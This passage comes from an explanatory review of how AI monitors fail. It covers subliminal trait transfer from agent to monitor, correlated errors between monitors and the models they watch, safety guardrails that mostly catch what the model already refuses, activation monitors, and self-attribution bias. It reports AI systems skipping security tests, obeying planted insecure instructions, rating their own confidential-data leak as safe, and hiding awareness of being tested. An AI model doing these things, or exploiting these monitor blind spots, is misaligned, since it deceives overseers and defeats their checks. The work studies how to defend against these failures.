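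Hong and colleagues had the strongest anchor, since the language model could not change the reference answers or the rules. On the benchmark, their rule-based checker accepted only 63 percent of correct answers because it could not parse many formats, but 96 percent of the answers it accepted were correct. This was enough because the update needs only one reliable correct answer per question and skips questions without one.

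For a coding agent, the build server's records could serve the same purpose, even if many good sessions leave no records. However, a learned reward model may add little where a rule works this well. Training with the rule-based checker alone gave 57.55 percent on MATH500, half a percentage point less than training with the updated reward model.

The labelled examples that Dash and colleagues used are also an anchor, but majority answers are not, at least in the strict sense, because the model being checked produces them. Majority answers worked in these experiments because they were usually right. In the smallest model that Pan and colleagues trained, about 75 percent of the majority labels were correct at the start and 88 percent at the end, compared with about 70 percent under TTRL. Li and colleagues made majority answers safer by using them only where the model's answers mostly agreed.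 For harder problems, their verifier selects among several candidate answers and skips the problem if it approves none. It also loses more reward for approving a wrong answer than for rejecting a correct one.

Agreement among an agent's attempts at a task is poor evidence about its conduct. Wrong answers to a maths problem tend to differ, so agreement is some evidence of correctness, but a bad habit recurs across attempts. If a coding agent skips the security test in nine attempts out of ten, a monitor that learned from the majority would learn to accept skipped tests.

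Comparing answers offers some protection against leniency. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) train one model to solve problems with checkable results and to compare pairs of its solutions. They found that models often overrate plausible but wrong solutions when scoring them one at a time, and identify the better solution more reliably when comparing two side by side. Becoming more lenient toward both solutions doesn't help the verifier, because the ranking stays the same. But a monitor usually has to judge a single session, with no second attempt at the same task for comparison.

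### How a trait passes through unrelated text

A monitor can have its own weights and still learn from text that the monitored model wrote. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that removing anything objectionable from model-written text before training on it can fail as a precaution.

Researchers start with a teacher model that has a particular trait, such as a preference for owls. The teacher writes sequences of numbers, and the researchers remove any reference to the trait. They then train a student model to produce the same sequences. Afterwards the student prefers owls too, although it was trained only on numbers. The researchers call this effect subliminal learning. The 2026 journal version of their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same result for broadly misaligned behaviour.

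Cloud and colleagues observed a trait passing from teacher to student only when both came from the same base model, meaning the same set of weights before anyone gave the teacher its trait. A press summary by Nature Asia gives the example of a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student. The need for a shared base model suggests that the trait does not travel through hidden references in the numbers, because a different model should then pick it up as well.

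Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that suggests why the base model matters. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as saying that a small enough training step on any teacher output, whatever its topic, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

The argument is short if training reduces the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let the base model's weights be θ, and let the teacher's be θ + δ, where δ is the small change that created the trait. For a given input, the matrix J describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's output therefore differs from the base model's by about Jδ. The student starts at θ, and one training step of size η changes its weights by ηJᵀJδ. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

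δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length is never negative, so the student's step points partly in the direction of the teacher's change whenever the two models' outputs differ on that input. The input can be a list of numbers, because the same weights influence the model's outputs about both numbers and owls.

A model with only two weights illustrates this. Suppose both weights are 0 in the base model, and the teacher acquires its trait when the first rises to 0.1. On an unrelated task, the output is the first weight plus twice the second, so the teacher's output is 0.1 and the student's is 0. A training step of size 0.1 changes the student's weights to 0.01 and 0.02. The second weight has moved away from the teacher's value of 0, but the first has moved towards the trait, and the distance between the two models has shrunk from 0.1 to about 0.092.

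If the student comes from a different base model, its output differs from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, and the two models' weights do not correspond. The calculation then gives no reason to expect the student to move towards the trait.

The theorem covers one small training step, while real training takes many and uses sampled text rather than the teacher's full output. It also assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights. Egan and colleagues instead gave their teachers traits through a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, and left the weights unchanged. The effect still appeared on seven new tasks, so it extends beyond what the theorem explains. According to Nature Asia's summary, the mechanism remains unclear and the traits in the original study were simple.

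Inherited traits also appear to be fragile. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which the trait disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training.

Their own contribution is a way to look for a trait without knowing what it is. They train copies of the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and record how the weights change each time. Skills vary with the dataset, whereas an inherited trait should appear in much the same form every time. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and S measures how the changes vary between datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

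û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖.

Dividing by the variation suppresses the skills. The researchers then push the student's weights further along this direction, and the student starts to bring up its favourite animal in unrelated conversations. The method always produces some direction, even when there is no trait to find, so a person has to inspect the result.

### How a trait passes through scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student model writes lists of invented words or of numbers such as 3.47, and a judge model scores them. The student never sees any text from the judge. Both use the same base model, but the researchers make the judge prefer a certain animal, either by starting its prompt with a sentence like "You love elephants" or by fine-tuning it. The rules for the lists exclude the animals' names.

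The judge scores each list by its log-likelihood, which is higher the more likely the judge would have been to write that list itself, instead of writing a rating. The student writes eight lists for each prompt, and training favours those that score above the average of the eight. Training runs for 80 steps.

Kim and Choi paired each run with another that started from the same point but used a judge with a different favourite animal. They then compared how much each student's probability of naming one animal rather than the other had changed, so any change that both runs share cancels out.

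The researchers tested 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two because too few of the student's lists followed the rules. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student moved towards its judge's favourite by a statistically reliable amount, though about 5 percent of such findings are expected to be false. The effects were small. The published figures convert to a difference of about 2 to 18 percent between paired runs in the relative probability of the two animal names. When students answered in their own words, their choice of animal shifted in only two of the twelve combinations sampled, and that evidence is weak after allowing for the number of tests.

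An intervention makes it fairly clear that the preference passed to the students through the scores. In two combinations, the researchers gave both students the average of the two judges' scores. The students changed as much as before, but the difference between them disappeared.

The signal consisted of simple scoring biases. A judge with a favourite animal gave slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with the animal's name, and it favoured larger or smaller numbers depending on the animal. Some of this bias came from the animal's name rather than the judge's preference. Kim and Choi repeated six combinations with different prompts. A judge that loved the animal passed on the preference in five of them, one that hated it in three, and one that had merely "read about" it in two.

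They also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 steps, six of twelve combinations showed a reliable effect, but in two of those six, the student had moved away from the judge's preference. The students' implied choices about their own manner shifted by at most one percentage point.

The preference did not pass detectably between model families. When a Qwen judge scored a Llama student or the reverse, none of the 46 combinations met the statistical standard. Nor did any of 16 tests with larger judges, even when the judge came from the student's own family. Their preference still affected these judges' scores, but they favoured different lists from those the student's base model would have favoured, with a correlation of at most 0.12 between the two patterns. A weak effect may have gone undetected, but the results suggest that sharing a developer or family matters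 much less than sharing a base model.

### What this implies for a monitor

Neither experiment used a monitor, so applying the results to monitors is an inference. Suppose a coding agent has learned to skip security tests. To build a monitor, the company has the agent's model write verdicts and explanations for thousands of sessions, then trains a copy of the same base model to reproduce them. Even if the company removes every session that involves a security test, the gradient argument suggests that the monitor's weights will move towards the agent's. The monitor might then treat skipped tests as normal.

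The risk depends on who wrote the text that the monitor learns to produce. Most monitors read the agent's sessions as input and learn to output a label. If people supplied the labels, the monitor isn't learning to imitate the agent, and the gradient argument doesn't apply. The argument applies most directly if the agent's model wrote the labels or explanations and the monitor has the same base model as the agent. A company that removes suspicious sessions but keeps the agent's own verdicts would therefore leave the source of this risk in the training data.

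Even then, it's uncertain whether the monitor would become more lenient. A model that tends to skip tests doesn't necessarily tend to approve skipped tests, and the owl experiments don't measure whether one tendency leads to the other. A monitor also runs with a different prompt from the agent's, and the fragility that Egan and colleagues describe suggests that a trait might not persist when the prompt changes.

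The monitor could also influence the agent if its scores are used as the agent's reward. Kim and Choi's results suggest that the agent could then pick up the monitor's incidental preferences, provided that both use the same base model. The agent and monitor might then make more of the same errors, even though the agent never reads any text from the monitor. The effects Kim and Choi measured were small, but they came from 80 training steps on models with one or two billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a commercial system.

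Kim and Choi propose a check that a developer can make before training. The developer scores a batch of the model's current outputs with two versions of the judge, one with a given disposition and one with the opposite, then measures whether the difference in scores favours outputs that would push the model towards that disposition. The check works only for dispositions that somebody has thought to name, but in their tests with rude, harsh and persuasive judges, it correctly predicted the initial direction of change in the nine combinations that showed any change.

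Researchers could test monitors for inheritance directly by giving an agent a known bad habit and having it label sessions unrelated to that habit. They would then use the labels to train two monitors, one built on the agent's base model and the other on a different base model of similar ability. If training reduced recall on the bad habit more in the monitor that shares the agent's base model, inheritance would be the likely cause.

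## How often monitor and model miss the same things

A monitor can miss the same things as the model it monitors even if it inherited nothing from that model, because systems that learned from similar text may find the same cases hard. This shared weakness matters more as companies rely more on AI monitors. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that AI monitors are now the main way these companies oversee the agents working inside them.

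### The rate of false agreement

Suppose two checkers judge the same set of false claims. A checker errs when it accepts a claim. Let E₁ be 1 when the first checker errs and 0 when it doesn't, and let p₁ be its error rate. E₂ and p₂ are the same quantities for the second checker. False agreement occurs when both checkers accept the same false claim. Its rate, FA, is the average of E₁E₂.

The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here is FA − p₁p₂. The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

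FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The term p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from correlated errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) use this formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* to calculate how much a second checker adds. If one checker misses 10 percent of false claims and the other misses 5 percent, the first catches a share of the second's errors equal to 1 − FA/0.05.

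| Error correlation | False agreement | Better checker's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5.0% | 0% |

If the two checkers' errors are independent, the weaker one catches nine in ten of the better one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.3, it catches only about half. In the bottom row, every claim that fools the better checker also fools the weaker one, so the second check adds nothing. The correlation can't go above 0.69 in this example because the weaker checker always makes some errors that the better one doesn't.

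The formula also applies to a monitor and an agent if carrying out a harmful command counts as the agent's error. Suppose the coding agent carries out 50 of 1,000 harmful commands in a test, and its monitor misses 100 of the 1,000, so the monitor's recall is 90 percent. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, the monitor misses about 25 of the 50 commands that the agent carries out, so its recall on the commands that do damage is only about 51 percent.

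### Why separate development doesn't make errors independent

Engineers of safety-critical software faced this problem decades ago. One way to guard against bugs is to run versions of the same program written by different teams and take a majority vote. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program from the same specification, and Knight and Leveson ran each on a million test cases. Most versions rarely failed, but several failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

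Communication between the programmers isn't needed to explain a result like this, because some cases are hard for everybody. Suppose two checkers never influence each other, and each has an even chance of erring on the hardest 20 percent of cases and never errs on the rest. Each has an error rate of 10 percent, so independent errors would coincide on 1 percent of cases. In fact both err on 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5 percent, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. More generally, if d(x) is the chance that either checker errs on case x, then

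FA = average of d(x)² = p² + Var(d).

The variance is zero only if all cases are equally hard, so a company that buys its monitor from a different developer should still expect the monitor and the model to miss some of the same things.

Some of the overlap that researchers measure in models' errors comes from flawed tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 language models to more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of them, all 37 models gave the same wrong answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. Some of this agreement came from flaws in the test, so an official answer that nearly every model rejects is worth checking.

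### CAPA, a measure of similar mistakes

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity because accurate models agree mostly on questions they both get right. Two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time would both be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent. An older measure called error consistency corrects for this, but it counts two different wrong answers as agreement.

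Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that fixes this, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement):

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. To compute it for one question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. Then average over all questions. Expected agreement is what independent models with the same accuracy would reach. For questions with k options, it is

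a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and a higher value means that their mistakes are more alike.

For example, two models that are each 80 percent accurate on ten-option questions and always put all their probability on one option have an expected agreement of 0.64 + 0.04/9, or about 0.644. If they give the same answer to 75 percent of the questions, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.644)/(1 − 0.644), or about 0.30.

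Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language models that act as judges give better marks to models like themselves. Nine judges marked free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers, and the researchers compared the marks with the answering models' accuracy on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent.

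The judges also favored similar models from outside their own families. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, all nine judges still gave higher marks to models that had a higher CAPA with them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks, because proving it would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

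The team also compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks and sorted them into five groups by accuracy. CAPA between models from different developers was higher in the more accurate groups. The models' answers were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so question difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, choosing a monitor from another developer will offer less protection as models improve.

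Similarity also affects training. Goel and colleagues took 12 pairs of models and trained the larger model in each on labels from the smaller one. The larger model tended to improve more on tasks where the two initially made different mistakes, even after allowing for the gap in their accuracy, but the correlation between similarity and improvement was modest (−0.35). A monitor that learns from another model's labels may therefore gain less if it already resembles that model.

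### What happens when two models are both wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure on more than 350 models. For multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer. On a Stanford leaderboard, pairs of the 71 models did so 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

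These percentages describe which wrong answer the models chose when both were wrong. They are not error correlations, and they don't fit into the formula for false agreement. A monitor that outputs only "harmful" or "harmless" can be wrong in only one way per session, so for such monitors the useful quantity is how often the errors fall on the same sessions.

The study gives better evidence about which models make the same mistakes. On the Stanford leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs with the same accuracy. Accuracy made a bigger difference there. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that two models with accuracy one standard deviation above average would agree about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company added 6.6 points, having the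 same architecture added 7.6, and high accuracy added about 5.

Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 picked the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A buyer who used one to check the other because they came from different companies would have gained almost nothing on this test.

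Kim and colleagues also used strong models to mark other models' answers, and found that shared errors inflated the marks. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it marks will score the wrong answer as correct. Judges therefore overrated most models less accurate than themselves. They underrated more accurate models because they marked correct answers as wrong when their own answers were wrong.

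### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires labels showing which claims are false, and the operator of a deployed monitor rarely has them. Gorbett and colleagues looked for a way to measure part of false agreement without labels. They tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from five families and ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets covering simple facts and comparisons, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and whether a film review is positive.

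The researchers asked each model whether each claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They also trained a linear probe on the model's activations, using labelled claims, to get a second reading of its verdict. Pairing the models on each dataset gave 498 combinations.

Their check needs no labels because it pairs each claim with its opposite. For example, one claim might state that 61 is smaller than 72, and the other that it is larger. Only one of them can be true, so a checker that accepts both has made an error, whatever the facts. If two checkers both accept both claims, they have made the same error. The rate at which this happens is therefore a lower limit on false agreement, which Gorbett and colleagues call the consistency floor:

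consistency floor = share of pairs in which both checkers accept both claims ≤ FA.

Say the checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, the floor is 6 percent and false agreement is 10 percent.

The check can't detect an error in which both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their verdicts look the same as two correct verdicts. More unlabelled data wouldn't help, since swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair turns a shared error into a shared success without changing anything an observer could record. Without labels, the best upper limit on the rate of shared errors is the rate at which both checkers accept the same claim. For outputs, the median of that rate was between 71 and 94 percent, depending on the dataset, which is too high to be of much use.

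The share of false agreement that the floor captures depends on how the checker fails. For the models' own outputs, the floor accounted for 71 to 98 percent of false agreement, partly because the models were biased towards saying yes. Correcting for this bias lowered the range to 30 to 78 percent. For probes on the three harder datasets where the researchers could build opposite claims, the range was 5 to 39 percent. The researchers had trained these probes on both claims in each pair, which made them more consistent. A checker that rarely contradicts itself has a floor close to zero even if it is often wrong, so a low floor does not show that the checker is safe.

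On those three datasets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, after the same correction. The floor computed without labels was only 2 to 11 percent.

The operator of a coding agent could run a similar check on a monitor by asking, in separate prompts, whether a command deletes a file outside the project and whether it leaves all such files in place. If the monitor answers yes to both, one answer is wrong. This only works if the questions are worded so that exactly one of them has a true answer of yes. Otherwise, the monitor could seem to contradict itself when it had made no mistake.

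The floor doesn't show which of the remaining agreed claims are wrong. To find those, Gorbett and colleagues took the claims that both probes accepted and ranked them by the confidence of the less confident probe. Among the 10 percent ranked most doubtful, 23 percent were false, compared with 10 percent of all agreed claims. The ranking needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes, so a company could use it to choose some of the claims it audits. Detectors trained to find false agreement did better in some tests on familiar data, but lost much of their accuracy on new datasets and sometimes did worse than chance.

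### When accuracy matters more than diversity

Gorbett and colleagues' results support many developers' assumption that a checker from a different model family will make different mistakes, but the practical benefit was small. The table compares same-family and cross-family pairs for two kinds of probe. A mass-mean probe separates true from false claims using the difference between their average activations, and a logistic probe fits the dividing line with logistic regression.

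| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, mass-mean probes | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False agreement, logistic probes | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Part of the reason is that two of the five families contained only one model each. These two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Even without them, false agreement between mass-mean probes fell only from 9.8 percent in same-family pairs to 8.9 percent in mixed pairs. The overlap from correlated errors fell from 4.9 to 3.8 points, while the overlap due to chance rose from 4.9 to 5.1. For logistic probes, false agreement was 8.4 percent in both groups. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models were related.

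Better accuracy had a larger effect. Two mass-mean probes both mislabeled 9.1 percent of false claims as true, compared with 13.3 percent for the same models' outputs when the outputs were "true" as often as the probes' labels. Nearly all of the improvement came from the overlap expected by chance, p₁p₂, which fell from 9.3 to 5.4 percent. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors.

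This result depends on how often the checkers err. If both have error rate p, the formula becomes

FA = p² + ρp(1 − p).

The following table shows what it gives as the checkers become more accurate.

| Error rate of each checker | False agreement at ρ = 0.3 | False agreement at ρ = 0.2 | Share due to correlation at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.8% | 7.2% | 55% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 73% |
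| 5% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 85% |
| 1% | 0.31% | 0.21% | 97% |

The probes in the experiment had error rates of around 20 percent, so they belong in the top row, where chance alone accounts for almost half of false agreement. Reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 removes 18 percent of false agreement in that row and 32 percent in the bottom row. A company whose monitors are already accurate therefore gains more from diversity, provided the alternative monitor is just as accurate.

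That condition is often decisive. In the earlier example, checkers with error rates of 10 and 5 percent and a correlation of 0.3 had a false-agreement rate of 2.5 percent. Suppose the company replaces the weaker one with a less related model that errs on 20 percent of cases. If the correlation falls to 0.1, false agreement drops to 1.9 percent, but if it falls only to 0.2, false agreement rises to 2.7 percent. A company can't tell from the developers' names which result it will get, so it has to measure both accuracy and error overlap on cases like its own.

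Adding more checkers helps less when they tend to miss the same things. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. An average correlation of 0.44 between the models' votes would produce this result under the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of votes and ρ is their average correlation.

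The claims in these experiments came from fixed datasets, and none of the experiments involved a monitor watching an agent. Gorbett and colleagues expect that errors may overlap more when one model checks text that another has written.

### Catching what the model already refuses

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compares monitors with the model they protect, which is closer to a real deployment. A monitor that flags a harmful request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks, sampled eight replies to each from Google's Gemma-4-31B, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Seven monitors then scored the same requests, each with its threshold set to flag 1 percent of 10,000 ordinary chat prompts.

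All seven caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered. The table gives the results for the test condition in which the model answered the most requests, 340 of the 647. In that condition, the share caught was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for refused requests as for answered ones. The last column, calculated from Karne's percentages, gives the correlation between the monitor missing a request and the model answering it.

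| Monitor | Input | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text | 63% | 55% | 0.08 |
| WildGuard | Text | 63% | 47% | 0.16 |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 55% | 26% | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 26% | 4% | 0.31 |
| Latent Guard | Activations | 66% | 24% | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 67% | 21% | 0.46 |
| Attention probe | Activations | 71% | 22% | 0.49 |

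The misses of the three monitors that read Gemma's activations overlapped the most with Gemma's failures. Ordinary test scores would not show this overlap. The attention probe flagged 45 percent of all requests and Qwen3Guard flagged 40 percent, but the probe caught fewer of the requests that Gemma answered. In a condition where Gemma answered only 71 requests, Llama Guard 3 flagged 77 percent of all requests but 35 percent of those 71.

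Karne checked whether the requests the model answered were milder ones that the monitors were right to pass. The check covered 344 requests that Gemma refused in some conditions and answered in others. For 86 percent of them, two independent graders both rated at least one of the answers harmful. Karne attributes much of the overlap to the model and the monitors relying on the same superficial features to judge whether a request is harmful.

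Combining monitors helped little. In 15 of the 21 possible pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than independent monitors would. The best single monitor missed 153 of the 344 requests. Flagging a request whenever either monitor in a pair flags it also raises more false alarms, and once Karne held the pair's total false alarm rate to 1 percent, no pair used this way did better than the best single monitor. All seven together missed 184. With the two monitors' scores averaged, only one pair did better than the best single monitor, missing 133.

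### What retraining achieved and what it cost

Karne then retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests, using examples designed to break its reliance on superficial features, and tested it on the other 197. The table shows its recall on test requests that Gemma answered and on 24 benchmarks not used in training, and its false alarms on two kinds of harmless prompt. All versions had a threshold that flagged 1 percent of ordinary chat prompts.

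| Training data | Recall, answered requests | Recall, 24 other benchmarks | False alarms, harmless prompts in a similar style | False alarms, harmless prompts with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original guardrail) | 24% | 44% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| New harmful examples, ordinary harmless ones | 98% | 64% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| New harmful examples, harmless ones in matching styles | 89% | 55% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
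| The same, plus a public set of difficult harmless prompts | 91% | 44% | 2.1% | 8.3% |
| Matching styles, plus harmless prompts with alarming words and a penalty | 88% | 52% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

The new harmful examples almost eliminated the misses, but the guardrail learned to associate their style with harm and began to flag harmless prompts written the same way. Adding harmless examples in matching styles removed most of those false alarms while keeping recall at 89 percent.

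Karne tried a more obvious remedy for false alarms, adding a public collection of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, but recall on the other benchmarks fell back to where it had started. Many manipulative requests share the style of that collection, and the guardrail had learned to treat the style as safe. An operator who keeps adding corrected false alarms to a monitor's training data could cause the same problem without noticing, especially if they test only for false alarms.

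The version in the last row added matched harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. It also penalised the guardrail for changing its scores on harmless text. These changes halved the false alarms on such prompts, which were still twelve times as common as with the original guardrail. Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on the deployment. They usually would be for a service where harmful answers are rare but serious, because recall rose from 24 to 88 percent.

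The main gap also appeared with a second model, Qwen3-32B, and similar retraining worked on Llama Guard 3. Karne retrained only text monitors, so whether the same approach would work for probes is unknown. All the requests were single messages in English, so the results are a limited guide to long agent sessions.

### How far to rely on a model's activations

Monitors with direct access to the model's activations do no better than monitors that read only text, and Karne's measurements suggest why. A direction in Gemma's activations tracks how harmful a request appears to the model, and Karne measured it in standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. Requests that Gemma refused averaged between 3.1 and 4.9, depending on the condition. Those it answered averaged 1.2 to 1.5, below the 2.1 that Latent Guard needed to flag a request. A monitor that relies on this signal will miss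 a harmful request if the model itself represents the harm only weakly.

Activations are more useful when a model represents something it doesn't write down, such as a plan, because a text monitor can't flag what isn't in the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic considers this increasingly urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

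*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. The researchers train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. A closer reconstruction means that the description carried more information. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

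Both parts of this tool start as copies of the model whose activations they read, so it depends heavily on the monitored model. This matters less when the tool only has to report what the activations contain, because its training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than a verdict about harm. If the coding agent knows that a command will expose a password and hides this, the tool's description may reveal it. But if the agent doesn't recognise the danger, its activations may contain nothing for the tool to report, and the knowledge would have to come from outside the agent.

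Lindsey writes that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't yet consider them finished. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

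## When an AI judges its own work or a copy of itself

A coding agent can act as its own monitor by judging whether a change it has just made is safe. This takes little extra computation because the model has already read everything relevant. A company can also give the job to a copy of the agent in a separate conversation. Researchers have looked for two biases in these arrangements. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text over alternatives that are as good or better. Self-attribution bias is its tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the action appears as its own. Researchers test for self-preference by comparing different texts, and for self-attribution bias by changing how the same text is presented.

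### How much self-preference survives a fair test

An AI judge may prefer its own answers because they are correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tests this on questions with known answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of that preference was for answers that were correct. Judges favoured their own wrong answers mainly on questions they had trouble answering.

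These judges may have been guessing rather than favouring themselves, since a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to mark it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by swapping the judge's inferior answer for an equally inferior one from another model. With s for the probability that the judge votes for the inferior answer over a better one,

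self-preference = average of (s for its own answer − s for the other model's answer).

The researchers applied this test to four earlier studies, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On one set of general questions, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own inferior answers with an average probability of 37.6 percent, but only 4.9 points of that remained after the comparison. The remainder was 9.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter model in the same family and 11.9 for the 32-billion one, so a more capable judge is not necessarily free of the bias.

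*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference without writing style as a factor. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. But judges still scored a selection about 0.4 points higher when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when it attributed it to another language model, regardless of which model had made it.

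### Rating an action in the conversation that produced it

Self-attribution bias is a more direct concern for monitoring, because a monitor usually judges one action rather than choosing between two. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models on code and on simulated computer tasks. In one test, a model wrote a patch (a change to a program's code) to fix a known problem and rated how correct the patch was. The program's own tests then showed whether it worked. The researchers asked for the rating in three ways:

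- in the same reply as the patch
- in a follow-up question, with the patch in the model's previous reply
- in a new conversation, with the patch in the user's message.

In the new conversation, GPT-5's ratings of its own patches separated working from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 with the follow-up question and to 0.89 in the same reply. Ratings of failing patches rose more than those of working ones, so a stricter threshold alone would not solve the problem, as it would have if all ratings had risen equally.

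A small drop in AUROC can mean many more misses. Suppose the ratings of working and failing patches follow two bell curves of equal width, and the company sets a threshold that wrongly flags 5 percent of working patches. That threshold catches 95 percent of failing patches at an AUROC of 0.99, about 63 percent at 0.92 and about 54 percent at 0.89.

Khullar and colleagues also tested unsafe code. They planted comments telling the model to do something insecure in a program, kept the patches in which the model had obeyed, and asked whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch presented as its own work. In a simulated email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times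 rarer.

Telling the model who wrote the patch usually changed its average rating by at most half a point out of ten. The effect of labels that Chae and colleagues found was also small, at about 7 percent of the range of their scale. The patch's position in the conversation had a much larger effect. Khullar and colleagues suggest that producing an action works like a commitment that influences the later judgement, though they haven't identified the mechanism. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

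### Why stored examples give false reassurance

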